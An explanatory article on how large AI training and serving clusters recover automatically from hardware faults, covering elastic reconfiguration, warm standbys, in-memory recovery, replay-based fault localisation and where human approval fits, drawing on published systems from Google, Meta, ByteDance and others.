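# Autonomous hardware repair by AI systems: when a system may reallocate its own computing resources after a fault

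## What does it mean for an AI system to reconfigure its own hardware?

Autonomous hardware repair means letting software respond to a broken computer part without first asking a person. In AI, it mostly concerns large clusters of accelerators, the specialised chips that train AI models and run them for users. When one of these chips fails, the software may stop using the machine that holds it, switch to a spare, or continue with fewer chips. This restores the computation, but a technician still has to fix or replace the broken part.

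Google's training of its Gemini 2.5 models is a clear case. According to the company's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the run used several pods of 8,960 TPUs (Google's own accelerators) across more than one data centre, and hardware failures interrupted it several times an hour. TPUs work in blocks called slices, which held between 64 and 2,048 chips on an earlier generation, as *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) explains. When part of a slice failed during the Gemini run, the training software continued on the other slices at about 97% of normal throughput while the failed one recovered. No person had to approve the change, and each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds. Without this mechanism, training would have stopped for ten minutes or more until healthy machines became available.

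The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. Google attributes about half of the lost time to these reconfigurations and the other half to rare cases in which the mechanism failed.

### Whose hardware, and who decides

A single Python program with a view of the whole cluster coordinated the chips and monitored the training metrics. Gemini was the model being trained on those chips, and it played no part in the decision to reconfigure them. The phrase "its own hardware" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that Gemini noticed a fault and moved itself to safety.

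People use the phrase "reconfigure its own hardware" for three different arrangements. In the literal sense, a model makes decisions about the chips it runs on, reading the alarms and issuing the command that moves its own work. Far more often, conventional software around the model makes these decisions, as with Gemini 2.5 and the Meta and ByteDance systems described below. Questions about what a model might want with its chips don't apply to these systems, because the decisions come from ordinary code such as a Python script. In the third arrangement, one AI system looks after the machines of another, as when a language model on a separate server diagnoses faults in a training cluster.

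The term "repair controller" covers whatever software decides on a repair and carries it out, whether it follows fixed rules or contains a language model.

### Faults, errors and failures

A fault is a defect or disturbance in hardware or software that can make a system produce errors or stop. An error is the wrong value or state that results, and a failure is the point at which the system no longer does its job. One need not lead to the next. McWilliam, Khan and colleagues, in *Zero-Maintenance of Electronic Systems*, a survey of self-repairing electronics, note that some faults lie dormant indefinitely and that a system may overwrite an error before it does any harm. Suppose that a stray particle flips a bit in memory. If the program writes to that cell before reading it, nothing happens. If it reads the cell first it has a wrong number, and if the wrong number crashes the process, the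 job has failed. (Papers on AI training are looser, and often use "failure" for any interruption.)

Faults also differ in how long they last. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, analysed eleven months of data from two Meta clusters. They class a memory error or a network link that briefly drops as transient, and degraded hardware that a vendor must repair or replace as permanent. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, which describes a fast recovery system, use the more practical test of whether training can resume on the same chips without a reset, repair or replacement. They cite two counts, in which a restart on the same hardware was enough for 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study on 256 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common accelerators). These rates are so far apart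 that neither can safely be applied to another cluster.

Silent data corruption is difficult to handle because the hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error signal, so the job keeps running. During training, each chip computes gradients, the corrections that a batch of data implies for the model's parameters, and the chips then pool them. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that one corrupted gradient can therefore contaminate the update on every machine, which also hides where it came from. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Meta in which 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Engineers found the faulty server by working out which one held those parameters. In that job, seven servers accounted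 for 37 interruptions from numerical problems of this sort, and the investigations took between several hours and several days.

### How a large job occupies its machines

A node is one server in a cluster and usually holds several accelerators. Each node in the cluster that trained Meta's Llama 3 had eight GPUs. A program called the scheduler assigns jobs to nodes. A large training job needs all its nodes at once, so losing one can force the scheduler to place the whole job again. The job periodically saves a copy of its state, called a checkpoint, so that it can resume from there instead of starting over. When a node fails, the work done since the last checkpoint is normally lost.

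One chip can stop thousands because of how engineers divide a model that is too big for a single chip. Tensor parallelism splits individual blocks of parameters across several chips. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers of the model to different chips, which pass their results along. In data parallelism, whole groups of chips work on different training examples and combine their gradients after each step.

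*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a stage of the largest model's training that used 16,384 GPUs in 128 parallel groups. Each group of 128 GPUs divided the model into sixteen pipeline stages and split the tensors in each stage across eight GPUs. If one GPU fails, its group is missing part of the model and cannot finish the step. The other 127 groups then stall while waiting for that group's gradients.

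However, the groups in this layout do the same work on different data, so a job can in principle lose one group and keep training. Elastic reconfiguration means continuing on fewer or different chips by redistributing the work in this or a similar way. The slices of the Gemini run are one example.

### The repair loop

The idea that computers should manage themselves predates large language models. In 2001 IBM began a programme called "autonomic computing", after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and blood pressure without conscious effort. IBM worried that computer systems were becoming too complex for the available staff to run. It wanted systems that would configure, heal, optimise and protect themselves, while people wrote the policies instead of adjusting settings by hand. Its engineers modelled such a system as a control loop that monitors, analyses, plans and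 executes.

Hardware repair in AI clusters follows nearly the same loop of monitoring, diagnosing, choosing, acting and verifying. The two Meta clusters studied by Kokolis and colleagues show each step.

- Monitor: every node runs health checks at five-minute intervals, on its GPUs, network links, file systems and so on.
- Diagnose: each check returns success, warning or failure for the component it covers, and several checks overlap in case one misses the problem.
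- Choose: the severity of the failed check settles the response. An inaccessible GPU or an uncorrectable memory error means removing the node at once. For milder trouble the scheduler lets the current job finish first.
- Act: the scheduler takes the node out of service, a step known as eviction, and puts the interrupted job back in the queue to run on other nodes.
- Verify: the node stays out until it is fixed and passes every check.

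Diagnosis is the weakest step in the loop. When one GPU stalls, a healthy GPU waiting for it may be the one that reports a timeout, and a poorly designed rule would evict the wrong machine. Wan and colleagues distinguish explicit failures, which leave an error message or exit code that points to the source, from implicit ones, such as a job that hangs. Over three months, ByteDance's system identified 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones. Verification is also important because a repair may fail or make things worse (a "false repair"), and the controller cannot detect this without a check afterwards.

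### Rules, learned policies and language-model agents

Everything in Meta's loop follows fixed rules. Engineers decided in advance which alarm leads to which action, so anyone who can read the rules can predict what the controller will do. But the rules cover only the situations that the engineers anticipated.

A learned policy replaces the hand-written table with a program fitted to past incidents or simulations. Its designers still set the list of possible actions, such as restart, replace or wait, but the program selects one in each case. The designers may struggle to explain a particular selection.

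A language-model agent is a language model that reads system data, such as logs and alarms, and issues commands through tools. Unless its designers restrict those tools, it has no fixed list of actions and can put together a command that nobody foresaw. This is attractive when a fault is unfamiliar, but it makes the system difficult to test beforehand.

Real controllers can combine a language model with a fixed rule. The model might write the diagnosis while the rule selects the repair, in which case the rule is still the decider. An agent can also end up managing "its own hardware" in the literal sense by accident. An agent that manages a cluster normally runs on other machines, but if the cluster also serves the agent's own model, a decision to evict a node may affect the chips the agent runs on.

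### Where people come in

People influence even the repairs they don't approve, because they wrote the controller's rules or chose its model and granted it access. Systems differ in when people can intervene in a particular case. Under prior approval, the controller proposes a repair and waits for consent. Under live supervision, it goes ahead while a person watches and can veto or stop it. With review afterwards, it acts at once and people examine the record later. A controller can also handle routine cases on its own and hand the rest to a person, which is known as escalation.

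A faster repair leaves less time to approve or veto it. A change that takes tens of seconds, as in the Gemini run, leaves no realistic time for approval and little for a veto. If a node stays in service until its current job ends, there could be hours for either.

Not long ago, people did most of this by hand. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that the training frameworks of the time lacked automatic recovery, so developers took turns on call to restart interrupted jobs. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), the team behind Salamandra, a family of language models with up to 40 billion parameters, still had to queue a new job by hand after every interruption. By contrast, Meta's Llama 3 training job stopped 466 times over 54 days but needed significant manual intervention only three times.

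### How often the question arises

Those 466 interruptions over 54 days, or 1,296 hours, give the often-repeated figure of one stop every 2.78 hours. Wan and colleagues present this as the rate of hardware failures, but Meta's count includes 47 planned stops, for example for firmware upgrades. The 419 unexpected stops come to one every 3.1 hours. Meta attributes about 78% of these to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, so the hardware rate was closer to one every four hours.

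The usual figure for larger jobs is a mean of 0.23 hours between failures on 131,072 GPUs, which Kim and colleagues cite as the reason for building a faster recovery system. The figure is a projection by Kokolis and colleagues, who calculate the mean time to failure as 1/(N × r), where N is the number of nodes and r is the rate of failures per node per day. Their larger cluster had 6.5 failures per thousand node-days. A job on 131,072 GPUs would fill 16,384 of their eight-GPU nodes and have about 106 failures a day, or one every 14 minutes.

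| Source | GPUs in the job | Time between interruptions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | up to 16,000 | 2.78 hours | Count, all causes, planned stops included |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | up to 16,000 | about 4 hours | Same count, hardware only |
| Kokolis and colleagues | 16,384 | 1.8 hours | Projection |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 100,000 | 18 minutes | Described once as an estimate and once as production data |
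| Kokolis and colleagues | 131,072 | 0.23 hours (14 minutes) | Projection |

The projection deserves some caution. Kokolis and colleagues validated it on jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs, a small fraction of the size in question. The larger cluster's failure rate ranged from roughly 2.5 to 17.5 per thousand node-days within a single year. At the smaller cluster's average rate of 2.34, the same hypothetical job would fail once every 38 minutes. At 16,384 GPUs, the method predicts failures about twice as often as hardware problems interrupted Llama 3's training, although that job ran on newer chips in a different cluster.

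A job on more than 100,000 GPUs probably stops between once and a few times an hour. Salpekar and colleagues report 18 minutes between interruptions, which scales to almost exactly 14 minutes at 131,072 GPUs and appears to confirm the earlier figure. But the same paper also reports 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day for a job on 32,000 GPUs. If those servers hold eight GPUs each, simple scaling gives one interruption every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs.

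At the upper end of that range, Salpekar and colleagues found that even automatically restarting a fully synchronised job took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves eight minutes for training, a productive time ratio (the share of elapsed time spent on useful training) of 44%. If an engineer had to approve each restart, her response time would lengthen the delay 80 times a day.

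## How does an AI workload rearrange itself after a fault?

An ordinary restart of a large training job involves several slow, sequential steps. Wan and colleagues describe these steps at ByteDance, where a restart at the scale of 10,000 GPUs often takes more than ten minutes. The scheduler has to find replacement machines, and each one needs its software installed. The job then loads its last checkpoint from remote storage and repeats the work done since. Repeating the work can take the longest, because many teams save a checkpoint only every 30 minutes or every hundred training steps.

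Faster methods skip some of these steps, but they keep machines idle, slow the workload or use extra memory. Which of these methods can work depends mostly on whether a spare machine is ready and whether the affected hardware still runs.

### Replacing the node with a warm standby

A warm standby is a spare node already checked and prepared to replace a failed one. ByteDance's ByteRobust system runs self-checks on each spare, installs the software, and then puts the machine into a low-power sleep. When the controller evicts a node from a job, it wakes a standby to replace it. The other nodes keep their software environments, and the job doesn't go back through the scheduler's queue.

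Someone has to decide how many spares to keep. ByteRobust treats machines as failing independently, each with the same probability p of failing on a given day. The number of failures among N machines then follows a binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly k failures is

C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k machines out of N. The pool size is the 99th percentile of this distribution, meaning the smallest number of spares that is enough 99% of the time.

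In a job on 1,200 nodes, each with a 0.2% chance of failing per day, an average of 2.4 nodes fail daily. Six spares would be enough on 98.8% of days and seven on 99.7%, so the rule gives seven. Those seven spares sit idle for a total of 168 node-hours a day. A ten-minute stall of the whole job wastes 200 node-hours, so preventing one such stall a day would roughly offset the spares' idle time.

The number of spares a job needs is sensitive to the failure rate. ByteDance keeps four spares for a job on 1,024 machines and two or three for smaller ones, which implies that about 0.12% of its machines fail each day. The larger Meta cluster that Kokolis and colleagues studied had 6.5 failures per thousand node-days, or 0.65% a day. At that rate, the job on 1,200 nodes would need 15 spares.

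Assuming that machines fail independently is also a simplification. One broken network switch can take out 32 machines at once, though Wan and colleagues put the probability of this at less than 1%. ByteRobust sometimes evicts a whole group of eight machines because it can't identify which one or two are faulty. A pool of four spare machines can't cover either event, so the job waits while the system prepares the remaining replacements.

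In tests that simulated evictions on jobs of up to 16,384 GPUs, standbys shortened the average restart by a factor of up to 10.87. In production, ByteRobust reached a productive time ratio of up to 97% during a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. The ratio fell slightly late in the run, when new code for training on long texts crashed several times and the cluster itself began to fail more often. A one-month job on the same cluster had a somewhat lower ratio. Standbys are only part of the reason for these high ratios, because ByteRobust also applies code changes without rebuilding the software environment and can save a checkpoint at every step for less than 0.9% overhead.

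ByteRobust still stops the training processes and starts them again. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHOENIX*, describe a "hot swap" that avoids this. The healthy nodes pause between two training steps, a spare joins them, and all the nodes set up their connections again. The spare can copy its part of the model from a node in another data-parallel group. It also needs the optimizer state, a set of running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter. The job divides this state among its nodes, so no second copy would normally exist. PHOENIX therefore copies each node's share to a neighbour's memory at every step, while the chips are busy computing, and the tests showed no consistent slowdown from the copying. On up to 512 GPUs the swap took about 40 seconds, and the job repeated at most the interrupted step. (The researchers triggered these failures themselves.)

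Xie and colleagues estimate the share of time a job spends running as M/(M + C), where M is the running time between failures and C is the time that each failure costs. They apply Salpekar and colleagues' figures for 100,000 GPUs, with 18 minutes between failures and a ten-minute restart. If the job saves a checkpoint every 100 steps of 20 seconds, it also repeats 16.7 minutes of work on average. The formula then gives 18/(18 + 26.7), or 40%. With a 40-second swap and half a step to repeat, it gives about 96%. (The 44% in the previous section left out the repeated work and counted the restart as part of the 18 minutes.)

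The 40% figure for an ordinary restart is too high. With checkpoints 33 minutes apart and failures 18 minutes apart, most stretches of training end before the next checkpoint, and all their work is lost. If failures arrive at random, the true share is closer to 22%. At this scale, frequent checkpoints are as necessary as fast repair. The 96% figure is uncertain because it assumes that a swap among 100,000 GPUs takes no longer than one among 512.

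Keeping a copy with one neighbour protects against the loss of one node. If both nodes share a switch, its failure destroys both copies, so Xie and colleagues suggest placing the copies under different switches. They make the very pessimistic assumption that each switch fails once in 10,000 steps, or about every two days. Even with separate switches, a job of 100,000 steps would then have a 13% chance of losing both copies of some data. Keeping a copy with a second neighbour cuts this to about one in 80,000, although the researchers consider one neighbour's copy enough for most jobs.

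### Continuing with fewer chips

The Gemini 2.5 run continued on its remaining slices after a failure instead of waiting for a replacement, which can save a job time. Suppose reconfiguration takes 30 seconds and the failed slice returns after ten minutes. The job loses 30 seconds to reconfiguration, then another 18 seconds by running at 97% of normal speed for ten minutes. It loses 48 seconds in total, whereas a job that stood idle until healthy machines arrived would lose the full ten minutes.

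This advantage shrinks the longer the slice is missing. At 97% speed the job loses nearly two minutes of work every hour, so after a little over five hours it has lost as much as it would have by waiting ten minutes for a replacement. Elastic reconfiguration is therefore most valuable during short outages, though it also helps when there are no healthy machines to wait for.

The figures in *Gemini 2.5* fit this estimate. The chips spent 6.6% of the run not computing, and reconfigurations took up about half of that time, or about two minutes in every hour. This is enough for four 30-second interruptions an hour. Four ten-minute interruptions would have taken 40 minutes.

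The rare cases in which elasticity failed caused about as much total downtime as normal reconfigurations, so each must have lasted far longer. Even when a controller handles nearly every fault in seconds, the few it can't handle can account for half of the downtime.

The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, but that figure also isn't a productive time ratio, because about 4.5% of the steps were repeats or rollbacks that engineers ordered while debugging the model. If these steps don't count as progress, the share falls to about 89%. ByteDance's 97% measures something else, so comparing it with the 93.4% doesn't show which system is better.

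In a small public demonstration, Google trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 48 TPU chips in three slices, using MaxText, an open-source library for training language models. During training, an engineer killed one of the worker processes.

- For about 13 seconds nothing seemed to change, and the job completed steps up to number 3,388. The software that tracks the workers then noticed that one had stopped responding and raised an error in the main Python program.
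- The program caught the error instead of crashing. It confirmed that the checkpoint from step 3,300 was complete, which took less than a second.
- It waited about 50 seconds for a new worker to start on the affected slice.
- Loading the checkpoint took 5.4 seconds, and the first step afterwards took 12.7 seconds instead of the usual 0.2.

Training resumed about 1 minute and 50 seconds after the kill. The job also had to repeat 88 steps, about 14 seconds of work. Google estimates that a full restart would have taken several minutes.

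Unlike the Gemini run, the demonstration used a mode called "pause and resume", in which the job waits until every slice is back. MaxText also has a mode that continues on the remaining slices, as Gemini's training did. The demonstration's hardware was also healthy, and replacing a broken machine would have taken longer.

### Recovering on the same hardware

In many failures, the training process crashes but the chip it was running on still works. The work doesn't need to move to another node, but an ordinary restart on the same node is still slow because the contents of the chip's memory are lost when the process crashes.

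In Leto, a system built by Kim and colleagues, a separate program called the state manager, rather than the training process, owns the memory that holds the model's parameters and optimizer state, so they survive when the training process dies. A second training process, the "shadow trainer", waits on the same chips with its setup already complete, including its connections to the other nodes. After a crash, the shadow trainer attaches to the surviving memory and takes over without loading a checkpoint.

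A crash in the middle of an update can leave some parameters new and others old. Leto therefore updates the model in small chunks and keeps the old version of each chunk until the new one is complete. It also stores redundant data in the node's ordinary memory so that it can reconstruct up to 16 damaged pages in every 1,024. Kim and colleagues tested this by crashing a job every ten steps for 100 steps and damaging some of its memory each time. The training loss matched that of an undisturbed run. Without the chunked updates, the loss was incorrect after the first crash and soon stopped being a valid number.

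These safeguards lengthen each training step by about 0.6%. With one model, the shadow trainer also took up 2.2 GiB of GPU memory, which crashed a job that would otherwise have fitted. Leto now shuts the shadow down when training needs the space and restarts it in a lighter form. Recovery for this model took 26 to 27 seconds with a fully prepared shadow and up to 52 seconds with the lightest one.

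Kim and colleagues tested recovery with five models on clusters of 6 and 72 GPUs, with one crash every ten minutes. Leto recovered in 6 to 19 seconds, 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpointing system for each model. With the largest model, a competing system that combined in-memory checkpoints with a prepared spare took 88 seconds, including 53 spent repeating lost work. Leto took 19 seconds and repeated very little work.

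These tests favored Leto in one respect, because the researchers killed the training process outright, and the monitor detected that within a second. A process that hangs can go undetected for minutes, and Leto does not shorten that delay.

Leto also needs working hardware, so when a chip or node has broken, it falls back on a checkpoint and a spare. Recovery averaged 11 seconds on the same hardware and 57 seconds on a spare in a test with four crashes of each kind. Leto's value to a cluster therefore depends on the share of failures that leave the hardware usable. On one small model, Leto raised the productive time ratio by 3.5 percentage points when a third of failures left the hardware usable and lowered it by 0.8 points when none did. At the 22.7% share counted at ByteDance, the gain would be about two points.

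In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs with a failure every ten minutes, the productive time ratio was over 95%, compared with 83% to 85% for the best alternative. This assumes that the hardware remains usable after every failure. If it remains usable after only half of them, the gain is about four percentage points.

### Choosing a method at run time

A cluster without spare nodes can continue training in more than one way, and the best choice changes as failures accumulate. *Chameleon* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller that chooses between two options. It can reroute the failed node's data to nodes that hold the same layers in other data-parallel groups. This takes effect almost immediately, but the extra work on those nodes slows every training step. Or it can redistribute the model's layers among all the surviving nodes. This balances the work better, but the nodes must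 first exchange parameters and restart training.

Chameleon compares the options by estimating how many training examples each would process per second until the next fault:

(B / t) × (D − s) / D

B is the number of examples in a step, t is the time per step after the change, s is the time the change takes, and D is the time from this fault to the next. Rerouting makes s almost zero but increases t, while a new layout increases s but keeps t lower.

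Rerouting around a single failed node slows a very large job much less than a small one. It lengthens a step from P + m − 1 units of time to P + m − 1 + m/(G − 1), where P is the number of pipeline stages, G is the number of data-parallel groups, and m is the number of batches that each group processes per step. With four stages, four groups and 16 batches, the step grows from 19 units to 24.3, so training takes 28% longer. With 16 stages and 128 groups, as in Llama 3's training, the same 16 batches would take only 0.4% longer.

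The weakness of this approach is that it depends on D, the time until the next fault, which nobody knows. The controller has to assume a value. If the next fault comes soon, the time spent on a new layout is wasted, but if it is hours away, even a small gain in speed makes up for that time.

Zhou and colleagues tested Chameleon on Huawei's Ascend accelerators. After a fault, training kept 96% of its original speed on 8 cards, 89% on 16 and 74% on 32. The 32-card job could have kept at most 75%, because it split each layer across eight cards, so one fault disabled all eight and left only 24 running.

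In a simulation of 32 chips with a failure rate of 10% per hour, Chameleon also processed an average of 1.23 and 1.36 times as much data as two systems that each use a single method. If that rate applies to each chip, it is about 3,000 times the rate in Kokolis and colleagues' larger cluster. Switching between methods helps most when failures accumulate quickly, as they do in this simulation, so the advantage on a normal cluster is probably much smaller.

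### Recovery when a model is serving users

A model that answers users has fixed parameters, so a crash destroys no training progress. The system can also rebuild a half-finished answer from the user's prompt. It does lose capacity, because one copy of the model stops answering for several minutes. Operators usually cover the gap by running more copies than they need.

Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*, counted the failures on one of NVIDIA's serving clusters over 18 weeks. The cluster had 918 GPUs and ran about 150 copies of various models. The copies restarted 5,762 times, or about 46 times a day, and the median recovery took 3.5 minutes. Very few of the restarts involved broken hardware. The researchers recorded only two hung GPUs and one contained memory error, and judged that at least 4,443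 of the restarts left the GPUs and their memory intact.

Their solution resembles Leto. A separate program owns the memory that holds the parameters, and a second copy of the serving software, already initialised, shares those parameters and waits on the same GPUs. The second copy takes over in under seven seconds, 13 to 29 times faster than a restart, and uses 4 to 8 GiB of memory on each GPU. If a GPU needs a reset or replacement, the system instead loads a saved snapshot of the initialised software onto a healthy GPU.

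The researchers estimate that this would have saved 79% of the GPU time lost to recovery. That is a small saving overall, because the recoveries used only 2,967 GPU-hours, about 0.1% of what the cluster could have supplied in 18 weeks. The estimate doesn't include extra copies, and faster recovery would matter more if it let operators run fewer of them.

They also sorted the failures with hindsight. They counted a restart as harmless only if, among other things, the machine reported no serious GPU error that week, but a controller has to make this judgement within seconds. The researchers acknowledge that meeting their criteria doesn't show that reusing the memory would have been safe at the time.

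*ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Huawei Cloud's system keeps a model running after a chip has failed. The system serves mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each piece of text. The experts are spread over many chips, so one failure can halt the whole model. After a failure, the system pauses the model, moves the failed chip's requests and the text generated so far to other chips, and reconnects the remaining chips. For a large DeepSeek model on 80 chips, this takes 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for a full restart.

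If the failed chip held experts, the system follows a flowchart. It uses duplicates of those experts if other chips have them. Otherwise, it can either give another chip the job and load the missing experts from disk, which takes about 53 seconds, or continue without them, which alters the model that users are talking to. ReviveMoE covers only single-chip failures.

Some serving systems don't recover the requests that a fault interrupts. The system in *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (2026) reports them as failed and leaves the user's software to send them again. This keeps the recovery code simple, but the user may see an error. Elastic serving is also possible within a single machine. *FailSafe* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) kept a model running on an eight-GPU server after up to three of its GPUs had failed.

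### What engineers decide before the fault

Engineers make most of the decisions long before anything breaks. When a fault occurs, the software identifies what happened and looks up the response, and the system acts within seconds.

| Source | Fixed in advance | Determined after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Size of the standby pool, alarms that lead to eviction | Which nodes to evict, whether enough standbys are ready |
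| Xie and colleagues | Table linking each type of failure to an action | Type of failure, which spare to use |
| Google (MaxText) | Minimum number of slices, length of wait, number of retries | Which slices are available, which checkpoint is complete |
| Kim and colleagues | What to keep in memory, fallback to checkpoints | Whether the hardware still works, which pages are damaged |
| Zhou and colleagues | Best plan for each number of lost nodes | Which stored plan applies |
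| Saereesitthipitak and colleagues | Error codes that rule out reusing memory | Whether to use the waiting copy or a snapshot |
| Li and colleagues | Flowchart for lost experts | Which branch applies |

Even Chameleon, which seems the most flexible, plans for faults in advance. While training runs normally, Chameleon works out and stores the best plan for losing one node, two nodes and so on. When a fault occurs, it retrieves the matching plan, so the choice takes almost no time.

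Engineers also decide when the software should stop trying to recover. In the MaxText demonstration, the job waited up to five minutes for a missing slice and tolerated ten failures over the run. If a slice fails while the job is writing a checkpoint, MaxText exits instead of retrying. PHOENIX replaces a node after a GPU memory error and first tries local recovery after a brief network fault, but a separate fallback handles software bugs and unknown failures.

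None of these controllers uses a language model to decide what to do. Their hardest decision is whether to trust the surviving hardware and the data in its memory. Resuming from corrupted memory is a much worse mistake than evicting a healthy node, because it can put wrong numbers into the model without anyone noticing, while an unnecessary eviction wastes a spare for a while.

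## How does the system find the faulty part, and how often is it wrong?

Even if a controller can replace a node in under a minute, it has to pick the right one. If it removes a healthy node, the faulty one stays in the job and can crash the job again. If the cause is a bug in the training code, replacing nodes won't help. How much a controller can safely do on its own therefore depends on how often its diagnosis is right and how much harm a wrong one does.

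### One symptom, several causes

Wan and colleagues list 55,365 incidents from three months of training at ByteDance, across 778,135 jobs. The table below combines some of their categories.

| Symptom | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA error | 19,968 | 36.1% |
| Processor overloaded or out of memory | 11,662 | 21.1% |
| Planned restart to change code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |
| Job hang | 5,506 | 9.9% |
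| Full disk or file-system error | 5,035 | 9.1% |
| Network (InfiniBand) error | 1,599 | 2.9% |
| Unexplained slowdown | 442 | 0.8% |
| GPU memory error, missing GPU or disk fault | 311 | 0.6% |
| NaN ("not a number", an undefined result) | 148 | 0.3% |
| Other | 1,112 | 2.0% |

Very few of these symptoms identify a broken part. The most common one, the CUDA error, comes from NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs. It can mean that the GPU failed or that the program gave it an instruction it could not carry out.

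The researchers also traced the causes of a month of incidents in jobs that used more than 2,000 GPUs. An "illegal memory access", in which a program accesses memory it isn't allowed to use, occurred 62 times. Infrastructure caused 21 of these and the engineers' own code caused 41, so a rule that evicted a machine after every such error would have been wrong at least 41 times. Infrastructure also caused 21 of 26 hangs and three of four NaN results, but infrastructure here includes remote storage and network-management software, so even these cases may not have involved a faulty node.

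The training data is a third possible cause. A failing chip can produce a loss spike, a sudden jump in a model's measured error, but *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists data quality, model design and training settings among the usual reasons for one.

### ByteRobust's order of checks

ByteRobust deals with this ambiguity by trying cheap explanations before expensive ones.

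1. Live checks: while the job runs, the software inspects the operating system every two seconds, the GPUs every ten and the network every thirty. If a GPU disappears or a disk fails, the controller evicts the machine at once. Network trouble often clears up by itself, so the controller waits for repeated alarms, such as two within five minutes.
2. Stop-time tests: if a job crashes for no obvious reason, the machines run tests suited to the error. After a communication error, they run NVIDIA's diagnostic tool, then test the links inside each machine, then the links between neighbours. The controller evicts any machine that fails.
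3. Retry: if every machine passes, the controller treats the fault as transient and restarts the job on the same machines.
4. Code rollback: if the job fails again, the controller removes recent code changes. If training then works, engineers examine the new code while the job continues.
5. Replay: if nothing else has worked, groups of machines rerun a reduced version of the job to find out which group fails.

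Some failures skip part of this sequence. For example, when an error message points to a particular piece of code, the system goes straight to a rollback, and it analyzes hangs and slowdowns separately.

In the 19 large jobs, a retry on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures, direct eviction after a live check 32.52%, rollbacks 9.20% and replay 1.23%. (The percentages fit a total of 163 failures or a multiple of it, so replay may have resolved only a handful.) Wan and colleagues don't say what resolved the remaining 34.35%. Much of it was probably eviction after stop-time tests and eviction of whole groups after a hang or slowdown, since their list omits both. In two production jobs they describe separately, group evictions resolved 24 of 249 failures, or about 10%, excluding planned code changes. If the 19 jobs were similar, stop-time tests could account for most of the other 25 percentage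 points, although some failures may have needed an engineer.

From the third step onwards, the controller infers the cause from whichever repair worked. A successful repair is weak evidence of the cause when a fault is intermittent. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, trained a small model 50 times on a GPU that had previously corrupted results, and only one run went wrong. A retry on that GPU would nearly always have seemed to succeed. Some of the 22.7% may therefore be cases in which a defective chip stayed in the job. The same could happen with Leto and similar systems.

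### Finding one machine by replay

Suppose one of 24 machines is corrupting results but has passed every test. ByteRobust divides the machines into six groups of four and runs a reduced version of the job on each group. It then regroups the machines and repeats the runs.

| Group | First round (rows) | Second round (columns) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 6, 12, 18 |
| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 7, 13, 19 |
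| 2 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 2, 8, 14, 20 |
| 3 | 12, 13, 14, 15 | 3, 9, 15, 21 |
| 4 | 16, 17, 18, 19 | 4, 10, 16, 22 |
| 5 | 20, 21, 22, 23 | 5, 11, 17, 23 |

If machine 13 is faulty, row group 3 fails in the first round and column group 1 fails in the second. Machine 13 is the only one in both groups, so the controller evicts it.

In general, with n groups of m machines, machine x belongs to row group ⌊x/m⌋ (x divided by m, rounded down) and column group x mod n (the remainder when x is divided by n). Here m is 4 and n is 6. Each row group contains m consecutive numbers. If m is no larger than n, these numbers all leave different remainders when divided by n, so any row group and column group share at most one machine. If m is larger than n, they can share up to m/n machines, rounded up.

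The groups can run at the same time, so the search takes two rounds however many machines there are. The test keeps the original tensor and pipeline parallelism and reduces only the number of data-parallel groups and model layers. The machines therefore exchange data much as they did when the fault appeared, and a stress test on a single machine can't reproduce that exchange.

However, the method works only if the fault appears in both rounds. If the fault has an even chance of appearing in each, the method succeeds a quarter of the time. The method also assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues report is typical for silent corruption. If machines 13 and 20 were both faulty, row groups 3 and 5 and column groups 1 and 2 would fail, and the healthy machine 14 would also become a suspect.

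Finding hidden faults is slow even with these methods. ByteRobust took an average of 71 minutes to resolve a NaN result, compared with 10 seconds for a GPU memory error.

### Evicting healthy machines on purpose

When a job hangs, ByteRobust compares the machines' stack traces, which show the functions each process is running. It treats the largest set of matching traces as healthy and the rest as suspect. It then finds the parallel group the suspects share and evicts the whole group.

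In one case, a job hung while testing a model's abilities, and the traces pointed to a pipeline of six machines. The controller evicted all six, brought in standbys and restarted training. Later, several days of stress tests showed that two of the six had defective GPU cores. Evicting the whole pipeline removed four healthy machines, but it also removed the fault without waiting days to identify it.

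Removing some healthy machines along with the faulty one often wastes less machine time than identifying the faulty machine first. Engineers once spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing a hang by hand. A delay of that length wastes 1,800 machine-hours in a 1,200-machine job, while keeping four healthy machines out for three days of tests wastes 288 machine-hours. In ByteDance's 9,600-GPU job, such an eviction typically removed six or seven healthy machines, which could return after testing.

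ByteRobust finds slow machines in a similar way. It collects traces every ten seconds and evicts the group that stands out most over five rounds. Ordinary health checks often miss such machines because, according to *GUARD*, they mainly test whether the hardware works correctly.

### How common is silent corruption?

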